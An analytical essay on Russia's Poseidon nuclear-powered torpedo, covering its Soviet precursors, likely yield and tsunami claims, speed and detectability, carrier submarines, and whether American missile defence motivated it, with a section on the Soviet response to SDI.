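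The designers kept the project secret even from the navy until July 1954. When Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, the navy's commander, heard about it, he replied that he did not need such a boat, according to We Are The Mighty. His officers disliked a submarine that had only one shot and had to come within 30 miles of its target to fire, according to The National Interest's *The Real Reason You Should Fear Russia's Status-6 Torpedo*. The navy preferred submarines with many ordinary torpedoes or with ballistic missiles, and the project ended that year.

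Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, revived the idea in 1961. The Soviet Union had just tested a bomb of more than 50 megatons, the largest in history, and Sakharov worried that no bomber could deliver it because they are easy to shoot down. He imagined a large torpedo driven by a nuclear engine that turned water into steam. By his own account, in AIP's *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, he described the scheme to a Rear Admiral Fomin, who was shocked by its "atrocious" character. The navy turned it down.

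Later accounts often treat the two projects as one. Rule credits the T-15 to Sakharov, and both Rule and Sutton (2015) give it a 100-megaton warhead. The dates make this very unlikely. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, yielded less than half a megaton. The navy rejected the T-15 in 1954, and the 100-megaton design dates from 1961.

The next part of the usual story is conjecture. Warrior Maven repeats speculation from other websites that Soviet engineers began work on a nuclear-powered torpedo in the 1980s as one of several answers to American military technology, and that the work continued from June 1992 under the name Skif. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on official Soviet documents about the wider response to President Reagan's missile defence plan, but no comparable evidence supports the story of the torpedo. Sutton instead dates the project to around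 the turn of the century. The T-15 and Poseidon are nearly the same length, but this is weak evidence of a continuous programme, because any designer who wants to fit a very large warhead into a submarine faces similar limits.

The evidence is much better from 2008 onwards. Sutton (2018) pieced it together from photographs, satellite images and Russian announcements in *Russian ‘Poseidon’ Intercontinental, nuclear armed, undersea autonomous torpedo demystified*. In 2008 the navy commissioned the *Sarov*, a test submarine with a hangar in its bow far larger than any ordinary torpedo requires. The shipyard lengthened the bow the following year. By 2010 a dummy weapon, 18 or 19 metres long, was visible in commercial satellite images of the quay at Severodvinsk. Rule had connected the *Sarov* with a revived T-15 by August 2014, more than a year before the slide appeared.

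On 9 November 2015, Russian television showed footage of Putin meeting his commanders that included a slide about Status-6, the weapon later named Poseidon. The slide described it as a weapon that would destroy important targets on an enemy's coast and contaminate large areas, making them unusable. The Kremlin called the broadcast an accident, but state media kept discussing the weapon. The Pentagon had already leaked its existence to American journalists, and in February 2018 it listed Status-6 among Russia's nuclear delivery systems in an official review.

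Two Russian submarines, the *Sarov* and the *Khabarovsk*, are strong evidence that the Poseidon programme is real. Some analysts suspected that the weapon was an invention, or a cover for another undersea project, and PISM recalls that Soviet commanders had fooled Western observers before. In 1955 they flew the same group of bombers over Moscow several times to make the fleet look larger, and in 1965 they paraded mock-ups of a missile. But a submarine costs far more than a repeated flypast. Russia began the *Sarov* when it had little money for submarines, and has since built another large one, the *Khabarovsk*, with no ballistic missile tubes and no obvious purpose except to carry Poseidon. The submarines are much weaker evidence of how fast the torpedo goes.

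### The warhead and the tsunami

Most experts now think Poseidon's yield is realistically about two megatons, the figure TASS reported in 2018. That is about 130 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and more than that of any warhead in the American arsenal. Popular accounts describe a 100-megaton bomb wrapped in cobalt that would flood a coast with a radioactive tsunami. USNI News' *Russian mystery submarine likely deployment vehicle for new nuclear torpedo* (2015) took the 100-megaton figure from the leaked images, PISM traces it to the state media coverage that followed, and Lemmer considers its source unclear.

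Putin reopened the question of Poseidon's yield in October 2025 by comparing it with the Sarmat missile. IntelliNews reports that he said Poseidon's "power output" was much greater, while National Security Journal takes him to mean the warhead. Even if he meant the warhead, the yield remains uncertain, because Sarmat carries several warheads and he may have been comparing Poseidon with only one.

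The idea of a cobalt bomb predates Poseidon. The physicist Leo Szilard described how ordinary cobalt around a hydrogen bomb would absorb neutrons and become cobalt-60, which emits gamma rays and has a half-life of 5.3 years. Sutton found that Russian news reports about the slide had simply cited this description. According to PISM, Cold War research showed that large-scale contamination would take many warheads and an enormous quantity of cobalt. The contamination would also fade, with about a thousandth of the cobalt-60 remaining after 53 years, or ten half-lives.

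Some Russians still claim that Poseidon could cause a tsunami. In October 2026 Vladimir Maltsev, who heads a Russian organisation that supports the navy, told a maritime forum in Moscow that the wave from its explosion could reach 200 metres, presumably in height. The American military studied for decades how well explosions make waves. Lemmer cites a 1968 handbook for the US Navy that found them relatively inefficient at it, and a 1996 report for the Defense Nuclear Agency that found that only 5% of the energy goes into waves in shallow water.

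On that figure of 5%, a two-megaton warhead would put 0.1 megatons into waves. Estimates of the energy of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami range from about one to five megatons. Gregg Spriggs, a weapons physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, has called the energy of a nuclear explosion "a drop in the bucket" beside that of a natural tsunami. This is fair for the waves from a two-megaton warhead, but a 100-megaton warhead would put five megatons into waves, which matches the highest estimate for 2004.

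The better objection is that an explosion makes shorter waves than an earthquake. An earthquake lifts a strip of seabed hundreds of kilometres long, and the resulting waves are so long that they cross an ocean with little loss of energy and keep flooding inland for many minutes. An explosion's waves start from a cavity at most a few kilometres wide. They spread out in a circle, weaken quickly with distance and tend to break on the shallow shelf before they reach the shore. To destroy a port, Poseidon would have to explode in or near it, where the blast would cause most of the damage anyway.

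The claim about radioactivity is more plausible, even without cobalt. An explosion in shallow water mixes its radioactive products with spray and mud, which fall back nearby. In 1946 the United States exploded a bomb of about 20 kilotons under water at Bikini Atoll and contaminated the target ships so badly that the navy gave up on cleaning most of them. A two-megaton explosion would be a hundred times more powerful. Lemmer expects heavy local fallout that could spread with the wind, but thinks a nuclear missile exploding above a city would probably destroy more of it than Poseidon would.

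### Four days to cross an ocean

At 100 kilometres an hour, a journey of 10,000 kilometres takes

10,000 km ÷ 100 km/h = 100 hours

or a little over four days. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes, in which time Poseidon would cover 50 kilometres. The table gives the journey time at other speeds, with the thrust power from the formula above.

| Speed | Time for 10,000 km | Thrust power |
|---|---|---|
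| 130 km/h (70 knots) | 77 hours | 9 MW |
| 100 km/h (54 knots) | 100 hours | 4 MW |
| 46 km/h (25 knots) | 9 days | 0.4 MW |
| 20 km/h (11 knots) | 3 weeks | 0.03 MW |

A submarine can shorten the journey by releasing the weapon closer to its target, but at 100 kilometres an hour the weapon would still need a day to travel 2,400 kilometres.

This rules Poseidon out for most uses of nuclear weapons. It could not destroy American missiles before they launched, and their silos are far inland in any case. It would also arrive too late to affect the fighting. Lemmer notes that some analysts therefore call it a third-strike weapon and concludes that it offers revenge. It can only deter, by persuading an American president beforehand that a successful first strike and a working missile defence would still not save New York or Los Angeles. In the earlier example with 400 interceptors, about three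 of Russia's 75 surviving warheads got through. Six Poseidons, one submarine's load, would triple that number if they all arrived.

### Hearing it and stopping it

Torpedoes make more noise at high speed, and the analyst Lukas Trakimavicius, cited in a May 2026 Asia Times survey of the debate, argues that more speed would make Poseidon easier for sonar to detect. Its depth may not help it hide either. In temperate oceans, a layer of water roughly 1,000 metres down traps low-frequency sound and can carry it for thousands of kilometres, so a noisy machine at that depth could be heard from far away. Sutton, in *Killing KANYON*, doubts that Poseidon was ever meant to be stealthy and expects it to take a fairly direct route, relying on speed and depth for protection.

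Russian experts make the opposite case for a slow Poseidon. One quoted in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* says it would be very hard to find at low speed and working depth. Both arguments are reasonable, but Poseidon can't be fast and quiet at the same time. A quiet crossing at 20 kilometres an hour takes three weeks, and a fast one makes enough noise to be detected. It might cross the ocean slowly and speed up near the target, if its machinery lasts.

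Once sonar operators have heard Poseidon, they still need a weapon that can reach it. A torpedo slower than its target can't chase it from behind and must start somewhere ahead, within a certain angle of the target's course:

largest angle = arcsin(torpedo speed ÷ target speed) = arcsin(50 ÷ 70) ≈ 46°

If Poseidon slows to 54 knots, the angle widens to 68°. The defender would also need a torpedo that works at a depth of 1,000 metres. The Russian expert concedes that some existing types could in theory intercept Poseidon with great luck, and Sutton thinks present weapons would struggle. Asia Times points out that in 1992 the US Navy retired its only long-range anti-submarine missile, a rocket that carried a nuclear depth charge 55 kilometres.

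Sutton's proposed defences all involve getting ahead of the weapon. Aircraft could lay sensors and torpedo-firing mines on the seabed across its path, or a submarine could fire a missile that drops a small torpedo in front of it. The United States seems capable of building these systems, and Poseidon's journey of several days leaves far more time to organise a defence than a ballistic missile does. But the defence would have to work in the middle of a nuclear war, after attacks on the defenders' ports and airfields. Putin's statement that nothing can intercept Poseidon is roughly true of today's weapons, but it would become less true if the United States decided that countering the threat was worth the expense.

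The United States could also attack the submarine before it launches Poseidon. Western submarines have trailed Russian ones since the 1960s for this purpose, although Russian boats have become quieter and NATO now has fewer submarines to follow them. Very few Russian submarines can carry Poseidon, however, so there are fewer to trail.

### Giving it orders

Leaders could change their minds during Poseidon's four-day journey, but the weapon would be hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. The very low frequencies that navies use to contact submarines penetrate only some tens of metres. Extremely low frequencies go deeper, but a transmitter takes minutes to send a few characters. To receive a clear order, Poseidon would have to rise from 1,000 metres or trail an antenna towards the surface, losing some of the protection that depth provides.

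Engineers could make Poseidon rise at set times to receive orders, but they would have to decide in advance what it does if no signal arrives. If it continues, nobody can stop it after the transmitters are gone. If it aborts, an enemy can cancel the retaliation by destroying the transmitters. The first rule is much better suited to a weapon meant to retaliate after a devastating attack on Russia, but it makes recall least reliable in just the kind of war for which Russia built Poseidon. Russia has not said which rule it uses, or whether recall is possible at all.

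The Russian expert describes a different proposal, in which Poseidon is sent out early and sits still somewhere in the ocean until a signal arrives. Asia Times cites an article by Thomas Siu that suggests the signal could come from Perimeter, a Russian command system intended to order retaliation even if the leadership is dead.

Sutton's reading of the design counts against this. The leaked drawing seems to show no buoyancy system, and a vehicle that can't hover must keep moving or lie on the bottom. Most of the ocean floor is several kilometres down, well below Poseidon's reported depth limit. A seabed version, also called Skif, may exist, and Lemmer describes a Russian support ship that could place and recover it. A treaty in force since 1972 restricts where states may put nuclear weapons on the seabed. Sutton expects the submarine-launched version to be a simple torpedo that follows a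 planned route. If it could roam the oceans by itself, Russia could launch it from a pier and wouldn't need to pay for a submarine.

The Defence Ministry has also advertised Poseidon as a weapon against aircraft carriers, which is harder to believe. A carrier can move 500 kilometres in ten hours, so the torpedo would need updated instructions or would have to find the ship with its own sonar. At 70 knots, the torpedo's own noise would drown out most other sounds.

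### Carriers and tests

Two submarines can carry Poseidon so far. The *Belgorod*, which entered service in 2022, is an older missile submarine rebuilt to hold six. TWZ's *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* says it also has other duties, which Lemmer expects to include spying and carrying a smaller deep-diving submarine under its hull. The purpose-built *Khabarovsk*, about 135 metres long, probably holds its six in flooded hangars along its sides, according to Asia Times. Asia Times also reports a plan for 30 Poseidons on four submarines, two in each of two oceans. Four submarines with six each could carry only 24, so the plan must include spares or larger submarines.

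American intelligence had counted at least 11 trials of Poseidon by the time of Lemmer's paper. Putin gave no distance, speed or duration for the October 2025 test, the first said to use the reactor, and Army Recognition noted that there was no instrument data. Janes describes the event only as a separation trial, which tests whether the weapon leaves the submarine cleanly. Norway has at least partly confirmed Burevestnik's long flight, but the claim that Poseidon ran on nuclear power rests on Putin's word. No second nuclear-powered run had been reported by early December 2026.

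The *Khabarovsk* began its sea trials on 16 August 2026. The news came from Russian military blogs, and neither the shipyard nor state media had officially reported the voyage when Nilsen's article appeared. The submarine is to join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a base for Poseidon. Work on a sister vessel, the *Orenburg*, began in 2025, and it is unclear whether the shipyard has started a third.

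In late October 2026 the Russian military expert Dmitry Kornev said that tests were continuing, probably from the *Belgorod*, and that this submarine would probably carry out the whole test programme before Poseidon enters service. Maltsev said at the same Moscow forum that the *Khabarovsk* would join the navy soon. Russian experts want more submarines of the *Khabarovsk* class so that at least one is always on patrol. Britain and France each keep four missile submarines to have one always at sea. With only two submarines, one of which has other duties, Russia would often have every Poseidon in port, where an American first strike could destroy them along with the submarines.

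## Did American missile defence cause Russia to build them?

Russian leaders say American missile defence caused Russia to build Poseidon and Burevestnik. Some Western critics of missile defence agree, while its supporters tend to regard this as an excuse. Russia has never released records of the decisions to fund either weapon, so outsiders have to judge from public statements, an incomplete chronology and the weapons themselves.

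### Russia's stated case

Putin's first reaction was mild. On 13 December 2001, the day Bush gave notice of withdrawal, he called the decision mistaken but said that it "does not create a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation", explaining that Russia had long had an effective way of overcoming missile defences. Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated the statement there in his *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001). The same day, Bush's press secretary agreed in the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) that Russia faced no threat.

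Putin had political reasons to stay calm. He had defied his conservative generals that autumn by backing the American-led coalition against terrorism, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin*, and he hoped for a new strategic deal with the West. He also wanted a legally binding agreement to cut each country's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. But the chief of the General Staff, Anatoly Kvashnin, warned that the withdrawal could lead to "a new spiral in the arms race".

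Starchak writes that Putin warned as early as 2001 that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. The statement of 13 December includes no such warning, but Putin did give one in 2004. After an exercise that included a test of a hypersonic glide vehicle, later named Avangard, he announced that Russia would soon have intercontinental weapons able to "adjust their altitude and course as they travel". He did not mention a nuclear-powered missile or torpedo in the passage he later quoted from that announcement.

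Putin's language hardened in the following decade. In November 2015, the week the Status-6 slide appeared on television, he said that Iran and North Korea were only a cover for American missile defence, according to TASS. He said the real aim was to neutralise Russia's nuclear forces and gain "decisive supremacy", and that Russia would respond with strike weapons that could penetrate any shield. When a missile defence site opened in Romania the following May, he told defence officials that "these are not defence systems" and that their launchers could easily fire offensive missiles. He also promised not to exceed planned military spending, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting on defence industry development* (2016). That points towards what strategists call an asymmetric response, which means defeating or avoiding a rival's system more cheaply, without building the same system.

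Putin made the argument most fully in a March 2018 speech, which Coalson and Schreck (2018) annotated for Radio Free Europe in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. He said that Russia and the United States were reducing their missiles under New START while the number of American interceptors grew without limit. He listed the sites in Alaska, California, Romania and Poland, along with five cruisers and 30 destroyers. He said that if Russia did nothing, "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted", and that it had therefore developed weapons that avoid the interceptors.

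In the same speech, however, Putin said that every Russian intercontinental missile already carried effective and modestly priced means of overcoming defences. If so, it is less clear why Russia also needed a nuclear-powered cruise missile. CSIS also argues that his complaints about missile defence contradict his calm statement of 2001. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because in 2001 he was talking about the effect of one decision and in 2018 about what American defences would "eventually" do.

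In the latest major statement, on 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided that the United States did not upset the balance. He singled out preparations to put interceptors in space, which "could nullify our efforts to maintain the status quo", and promised that Russia would "respond appropriately", according to the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025). He did not name Golden Dome, but he was clearly referring to it. Russia and China had already raised concerns about the programme in a joint statement that May, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* notes. Burevestnik made its long flight a month after Putin's remarks. Russia began developing the missile before Golden Dome existed, so the programme can't be why Russia started it, though it may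 be a reason to finish it.

These statements are weak evidence of motive, because Putin would probably have blamed American defences whatever the real reason. The explanation makes Russia the injured party, appeals to Western critics of missile defence and flatters the weapons. Suppose the chance that he would give it is 95% if it is true and 80% if it is false. Someone who began with even odds should then raise their confidence only slightly:

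0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The same caution applies to Putin's statements in 2001. He wanted a deal with Bush, so he had good reason to say that Russia felt safe, whether or not he believed it.

### Why a thin defence could still cause alarm

The best case for Russia's explanation is that it feared interceptors the United States had not yet built. The Carnegie Endowment's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) describes the existing defences as porous, with 11 successes in 19 tests, but argues that Russia worries about future ones that could cancel its deterrent and expose it to coercion. An analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, similarly argues that Russia's existing missiles can destroy any adversary "both today and tomorrow", and that Burevestnik and Poseidon are meant for defences further in the future. Hecla and Kemp also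 give hedging against future defences as the first of two likely reasons for Burevestnik.

The ships on Putin's list show how a thin defence might thicken. In November 2020 an American destroyer hit a target of intercontinental range with a new interceptor that the navy had developed against shorter-range missiles. If each of the 35 ships carried ten of these, and all were in the right waters, the total would be

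44 + (35 × 10) = 394 interceptors

This is close to the 400 in the earlier example. The navy does not have that many interceptors to spare, and its ships have other work to do. But once a factory has built an interceptor, a crew can load it onto a ship in far less time than Russia needs to develop a new kind of missile. If work on Burevestnik began in 2001, it took 24 years to reach the first long flight. So a government that waits until the defence exists before developing a weapon to get past it may be decades late.

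Hedging can be rational even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a Russian planner thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the United States will one day have a defence good enough to threaten Russia's second strike. A hedge is then worth buying now if it costs less than a tenth of what Russia would pay for it once such a defence existed. Even a tenth is a great deal of money for a government that regards its nuclear arsenal as the guarantee of its survival.

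Decoys are a much cheaper way to protect against missile defences, but an interceptor in orbit could hit a missile in its first few minutes, before it has released any. A planner who expected the United States to put interceptors in space would therefore want some weapons that don't travel through space.

The fear also came from American long-range precision weapons. Starchak writes that Russia fell behind in such weapons after the Soviet collapse, and that many of its experts hoped the New START negotiations would limit the American ones. The treaty did not limit them, and later talks on missile defence failed. Russia's 2014 military doctrine listed both missile defence and non-nuclear precision weapons as dangers, and Moscow worried about a scenario in which the United States would use both.

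Some American critics say they predicted this. Philip Coyle, who worked on nuclear policy under four presidents, told Live Science (*Will the US Be Able to Stop Russia's New Arsenal*) that he and others had warned the Bush administration "this is what Russia would do". Gronlund called the 2018 announcement a predictable reaction. Even Costlow (2021), who rejects limits on defences in *The Folly of Limiting U.S. Missile Defenses for Nuclear Arms Control*, notes that such views are widespread. He quotes Jeffrey Lewis, who doubts that Russia will restrict its new weapons unless Washington limits the defences they were meant to defeat.

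A prediction made in advance is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but Coyle was recalling his warning 17 years later. Kvashnin's warning is on record from 2001, but it was very general. A forecast that Russia would build new nuclear weapons would also have come true if Russia had built them for different reasons.

### Other reasons to build them

Pavel Baev, a specialist on the Russian military, thinks that design bureaus sold Putin old projects as new ones. In a comment quoted by Cooper, he traces them to the 1980s, when Soviet engineers worked on answers to President Reagan's missile defence plan. In The National Interest's *Why is Russia Building Nuclear Powered Cruise Missiles?* (2018), Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the Russian armed forces, described the purpose as "keeping capacity alive", so that Russia does not lose its best scientists and engineers, even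 if their weapons have no real mission. Burevestnik fits this account because it comes from VNIIEF, the institute chiefly responsible for designing Russia's nuclear warheads. VNIIEF employs many nuclear physicists, so it has a clear interest in a missile that needs a reactor.

Cooper is not entirely convinced. He warns against assuming that Russian arms makers lobby as American ones do, and thinks the leadership probably began by asking the Defence Ministry and General Staff for ways to counter American defences. He also wonders whether the generals believed in the danger or saw a chance to get more money. Independent experts such as Aleksei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin could have questioned the generals' claims, but Cooper doubts anyone consulted them. Putin denied in 2018 that the weapons were Soviet leftovers, though he admitted they drew on some older ideas.

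The second reason Hecla and Kemp give for Burevestnik is psychological. They call it a "prestige weapon", in a tradition that includes Poseidon and goes back to the Soviet bomb of more than 50 megatons. Such a weapon is frightening because it is new, even if it adds little militarily. The wish for prestige helps explain the animated films and the public vote on names, in which Russia claimed 7.6 million people took part. But the publicity doesn't show whether Russia wanted prestige or deterrence, because a weapon can't deter the other side unless they know about it.

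Intimidation could also serve more immediate purposes. CSIS links the 2025 test of Burevestnik to Putin's efforts to stop the United States sending Tomahawk cruise missiles to Ukraine. Edwards and Subkhanberdina of CNN report that analysts saw the later publicity for both weapons as an attempt to discourage Western support for Ukraine. The timing of the test is not strong evidence for this, because Washington had already backed away from sending Tomahawks after the two presidents spoke by telephone on 16 October, five days before the missile flew, and October is within the usual test season on Novaya Zemlya.

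Domestic politics clearly shaped the 2018 speech. Presidents usually give this address in December, but the Kremlin moved it to March, shortly before the election, and chose a hall with large screens. Putin was certain to win but had little good economic news. According to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, he was speaking mainly to Russian voters because the Kremlin feared a low turnout. *Putin's Saber-Rattling Bodes Ill for Strategic Stability* (Saradzhyan, 2018) mentions a reported target of 70% turnout with 70% of the vote for Putin. The weapons projects already existed, and according to Cooper, officials argued until the last moment about how much to reveal because the weapons had been among Russia's most closely guarded secrets.

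Putin may also have wanted something to trade. He told parliament that Russia had announced its plans in 2004 mainly to get the Americans to negotiate. A Russian newspaper editor quoted by Cooper called the 2018 speech an "exotic way of inviting the USA to the negotiating table". PISM's *Military Application of Nuclear Propulsion* (2019) noted that Russia was presenting Burevestnik as a way to open new areas of arms control, although its failed tests had made it look more like propaganda.

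Finally, New START did not cover either weapon, so Russia could build them without giving up any of the missiles the treaty allowed. Starchak notes that by 2018 Russia had stopped work on a rail-based missile and another called Rubezh, both of which the treaty would have counted, and had moved the money to weapons outside any agreement. The treaty may have mattered less to this choice than that suggests, since Cooper cites a defence industry source who said Russia could not afford both Rubezh and Avangard and judged Avangard more useful.

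### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about what Russia would build and when.

| Explanation | When work begins | Kind of weapon | Number | Effect of American reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a future defence | When limits on defences are in doubt | Avoids interceptors and survives a first strike | Enough to deter by itself | Work slows if the limits are binding |
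| Promotion by institutes | When money is available | Something they have already studied | A few | None |
| Prestige and intimidation | At any time | New and frightening | A few | None |
| The 2018 election | Shortly before 2018 | Impressive on film | None needed | None |
| Bargaining | Before or during talks | Something the United States wants banned | A few, with the threat of more | Russia offers a trade |
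| Gap in the treaty | After New START is drafted | Outside the treaty's definitions | Enough to add to the permitted total | None, unless a new treaty covers it |

The election and the treaty could not have been the original causes, because the navy commissioned Poseidon's test submarine in 2008, two years before New START and ten before Putin's speech. American plans for a fast conventional strike are also an unlikely original cause, since Cooper dates them from about 2010, but they may have persuaded Russia to keep up the funding.

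Burevestnik's start date is less certain. TASS's *Burevestnik cruise missile processes large stock of data with AI* says only that work began after the United States quit the treaty in December 2001, though Bush only gave notice of withdrawal that month. The Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, cited by Hecla and Kemp, put the start in 2001. Alam (2026), an Indian analyst, gives 2011. If *Izvestia* is right and the notice caused the programme, Russia must have started it in the last 18 days of the year. It seems more likely that work was already under way, perhaps because Moscow expected the withdrawal, or that someone later chose a date that suited the official story.

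Avangard's history is better documented. The Carnegie Endowment takes its first test, in about 2004, as support for Putin's account because it came only two years after the treaty ended. But two years is very little time to design and build a hypersonic glider, and Cooper found that its makers had probably been working on one since the 1990s. He still considers it plausible that the American withdrawal led Russia to concentrate on the project. The withdrawal may also have turned Burevestnik and Poseidon from ideas or small research efforts into funded programmes.

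Poseidon and Burevestnik both avoid the interceptors that Russia complains about, as we would expect if it built them out of fear of American missile defence. But a government with that fear would also worry about losing weapons to a first strike, and these two are less well suited to surviving one, because Burevestnik's probable base is publicly known and Poseidon's submarines will often be in port. If Russia was mainly worried about losing its retaliatory force, it might have done better to buy more truck-mounted missiles, more missile submarines and better decoys.

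Ordinary cruise missiles avoid the same interceptors, and Russia already had plenty of them. Soviet designers had proposed a giant nuclear torpedo before the United States had any missile defence, and had studied nuclear aircraft engines since the 1950s. This strongly suggests that the design institutes influenced the choice of weapons. If the leadership asked for weapons to beat missile defences, each institute would naturally have offered what it knew how to build.

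In the earlier example, raising the number of interceptors from 44 to 400 stopped another 61 of Russia's surviving warheads. If one exotic weapon in three gets through, Russia would need about 180 of them to replace those 61 warheads. Russia reportedly plans 30 Poseidons and has given no figure for Burevestnik. In 2018 its finance minister said that the new weapons required no extra money and that military spending would fall.

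The small numbers fit well with prestige and the institutes' interests as motives, but they do not rule out fear of American defences. At the same rate of success, 30 weapons would mean ten more nuclear explosions, a terrible prospect for any American president. Russia could also build a few to learn how to make them, then add more if a large American defence appeared. According to Starchak, Russian leaders and pro-government experts argue that even a very small number is enough.

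### What happened when Washington offered reassurance

Patrycja Bazylczyk and Hannah Freeman of CSIS make the strongest case against Russia's account. They find it difficult to accept that American missile defence was the "root cause" of Russia's new weapons, because the United States intended its defences for other enemies and repeatedly tried to meet Russian concerns. It kept talking to Russia about cutting offensive forces, offered more transparency, and pursued joint missile defence exercises and development. Kile confirms in *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not undermine the deep cuts in nuclear weapons that both presidents had pledged a month earlier.

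Each government says that the other refused to cooperate. In 2007 Putin proposed a joint defence system in Azerbaijan, though Coalson and Schreck write that Moscow soon appeared to expect nothing from the proposal. In 2016 the American ambassador, John Tefft, said that NATO had offered shared facilities where Russians could see how the European defences worked, and that Russia had walked out of the talks. Putin complained the same year that the Americans offered discussion but no joint work. The Russian refusal is some evidence against sincere fear, since a government frightened of a defence ought to want a closer look at it. This evidence is limited because Russians could have learned about the interceptors of 2016 from a visit, but nothing about those of 2035.

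Article V of New START made a more formal concession by banning both countries from converting launchers for offensive missiles to hold interceptors. According to CSIS, Russia had worried that the United States could convert such silos back and quickly deploy extra offensive missiles. The ban therefore mostly addressed Russia's fear of those missiles, and the United States could still build as many interceptors as it liked in new silos or on ships. Around 2011 Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that the defences would not be aimed at its forces, and the Obama administration refused.

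The most useful test came in 2009, when President Obama scaled back Bush's programme and cancelled a plan to put ten long-range interceptors in Poland. He and President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START the following April. If American defences were the only reason for Poseidon, Russia would have had good reason to slow down. But work on the test submarine and a dummy weapon continued through 2009 and 2010. Either the programme was by then continuing regardless of American policy, or Russian planners gave little weight to a decision that the next president could reverse. Such caution would have been partly justified, since Obama himself decided in 2013 to add 14 interceptors in Alaska.

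The United States has never tried a binding limit on the number and type of its interceptors, the one form of reassurance that would test Russia's claim directly. Russia might have refused that as well. Starchak describes the Russian government as seeing negotiation mainly as a way to extract concessions and believing that the new weapons put it ahead. Lavrov, by then foreign minister, said that Russia could discuss limits on the weapons only together with the reasons for their creation. That offer does not show whether Russia was frightened or merely ambitious, because either kind of government would make it.

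### How far the programmes were a reaction

The end of the ABM Treaty probably helped turn both weapons from ideas into funded programmes. Russia seems to have reacted to the loss of any limit on future American defences, and American precision weapons later added to its concern. The interceptors in place were too few to explain much. The institutes' interests best explain why Russia chose a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo when simpler countermeasures were available, and politics explains why Putin unveiled them when he did.

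CSIS is therefore right that missile defence is not a sufficient explanation. But its argument from American intentions bears on whether Washington deserves blame, not on whether it caused a Russian response, which depends on what Moscow feared, reasonably or not. CSIS also points to Russia's aggression and nuclear expansion since 2010. These may explain why the United States now wants Golden Dome, but they can't explain why Russia developed a torpedo whose test submarine entered service in 2008.

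The critics go too far if they mean that Russia would have had no such weapons if the treaty had survived. The institutes would still have wanted work, and the treaty did nothing to limit precision missiles. But the institutes would have lost their best argument for funding. The case that Russia was reacting to American defences is stronger for Avangard, which Putin publicly connected with other countries' growing arsenals in 2004, than for Burevestnik or Poseidon, whose early years are mostly hidden. Funding records from about 2000 to 2008 could settle much of the dispute, particularly if they showed whether the generals asked for these two weapons or the institutes offered them.

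## How have other states answered a rival's defences?

Russia's records on Poseidon and Burevestnik are closed, but historians can read many of the Soviet papers on the response to an earlier American missile defence programme. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme to find ways of shooting down Soviet ballistic missiles, partly from space. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry, kept official documents and notes on the Soviet reaction. Podvig used these papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, to reconstruct what the Soviet Union did.

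A state that fears a rival's defences can respond in six ways. It can build more missiles or warheads than the defence can handle, or add decoys so that the defender wastes interceptors. It can avoid the defence by another route, as Russia intends to do with Poseidon and Burevestnik, or attack the radars and satellites on which the defence depends. It can also copy the defence or negotiate limits. Between 1983 and 1988 the Soviet Union worked on all of these except building more missiles or warheads.

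### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, but they did little new for two years. Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production, in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found none related to Reagan's plan. That August the Soviet government proposed a treaty against space weapons and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier diplomacy.

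The commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess the lasers and particle beams that SDI was expected to use. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical, because their own programme to destroy warheads with lasers had failed in 1978. Velikhov's group concluded that even prototypes of such weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The defence industry proposed to match the American programme anyway, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large packages. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences, including new versions of the system around Moscow and short-range defences for missile silos. SK-1000, under the ministry that built missiles and spacecraft, covered space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons and weapons for striking the ground from orbit. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union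 needed it, without committing the country to deploying anything.

The most spectacular project was Skif, a space station armed with a laser (unrelated to the seabed version of Poseidon with the same name). The industry had orders to put one in orbit by 1986, even if only a mock-up. By the time it was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to negotiate a ban on weapons in space, and in February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The rocket took off in May. According to Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, the 80-ton spacecraft was upside down when it fired its engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. Work on a successor had stopped by September.

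By then the Soviet Union had turned to an asymmetric response. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and failed to agree on limits to SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked the military and the industry to speed up work on countermeasures, and in the summer of 1987 the Politburo received two programmes. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would give ballistic missiles faster-burning engines, better decoys and warheads that could manoeuvre or glide. Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") would attack the satellites an American defence would need. Most of the projects relied on proven technology.

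Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. If it cost one unit, then D-20 cost 20 and SK-1000 more than 100, so its share of the price of copying SDI was at most

1 ÷ (20 + 100) ≈ 0.8%

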